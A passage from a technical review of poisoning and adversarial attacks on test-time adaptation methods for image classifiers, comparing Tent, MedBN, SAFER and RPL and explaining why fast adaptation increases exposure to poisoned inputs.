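| Static network | 80.1 / 37.6 | 75.3 / 21.5 | 62.6 / 7.3 |
| Adversarially trained static network | 58.1 / 57.8 | 51.9 / 51.8 | 38.0 / 37.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 / 27.8 | 72.2 / 25.1 | 63.2 / 9.5 |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8 / 25.0 | 70.8 / 25.5 | 60.6 / 10.9 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.5 / 79.5 | 69.4 / 62.1 | 59.5 / 51.7 |

MedBN makes little difference here, as one would expect when it takes the median over a batch with no clean majority. SAFER greatly improves robustness on all three collections, but its clean accuracy is one to four points lower than Tent's.

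These figures include the attacked images, so they do not isolate the harm to other users. The PACS tests with half the images attacked give some indication of that harm. If clean and attacked images did not affect each other, accuracy should lie midway between the two figures in the table. The static network scores 58.6%, close to its midpoint of 58.8%. Tent scores 53.1% against a midpoint of 56.6%, which suggests that mixing the images lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points. The corresponding loss with SAFER was about 1.4 points.

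Part of SAFER's benefit comes from altering the images. In a separate comparison on PACS with every image attacked, Tent with SAFER was 79.8% accurate. Averaging the same five views equally gave 76.8%, and applying JPEG compression to each image gave 75.8%. With half the images attacked, SAFER gave 80.8% and JPEG compression gave 80.1%, although JPEG compression needs one pass through the network instead of five.

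Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knows about SAFER, using the art paintings from PACS. This attacker averages the gradient over freshly drawn random copies at every PGD step. With one draw per step, accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% for three versions of SAFER. With eight draws it fell to 6% or 7%, only a few points above Tent without SAFER. They give 80% to 84% as the starting accuracy for this test, while their other experiments put accuracy under the prepared attack at about 73%, but the drop is large from either figure. Strengthening the prepared attack by replacing PGD with AutoAttack on the separate model made almost no difference (73.3% against 73.1%). Koziak and Guo therefore claim protection only against prepared attacks.

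### Speed of learning and exposure

A running average shows why fast learning and resistance to poisoning conflict. If each new input has weight $a$, then after $k$ inputs the share of the average that comes from them is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

With $a = 0.1$, ten inputs determine 65% of the average. With $a = 0.005$, they determine only 5%, and it takes 139 inputs to determine half. The formula gives the same weight to a poisoner's inputs as to the first examples of a new attack, which the defender wants to learn from. A defence that can learn a new attack from ten examples must therefore let ten inputs change it substantially. Dai and colleagues' definition of resilience requires recovery within a short time, which favours large updates.

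Experiments with gradient updates show the same pattern. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks* compares Tent with RPL, a method that trains on pseudo-labels with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. After 40 clean batches of foggy CIFAR-10 images, Tent was slightly more accurate than RPL (85.40% against 83.97%). After 40 poisoned batches, Tent's accuracy on foggy images had fallen by 12.53 percentage points and RPL's by 7.73. Test-time training changes far more of the network than either method and was easier to poison.

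Poisoned inputs can lower a model's accuracy by more than adapting to clean inputs raised it, because an attacker selects harmful inputs while ordinary ones arrive by chance. In one test of test-time training, 5,000 clean images raised accuracy by 8.50 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.60 points.

To learn faster from some inputs than from others, a defender needs a reason to trust them more, and human labels would provide one. The defender could also test each update on a few labelled images and keep it only if it passes. This test might catch a general loss of accuracy, but it would miss an attack like Nguyen and Nguyen's unless the test images happened to carry the trigger. It would also come too late to stop an attack on batch statistics if the model had already made its predictions for the batch.
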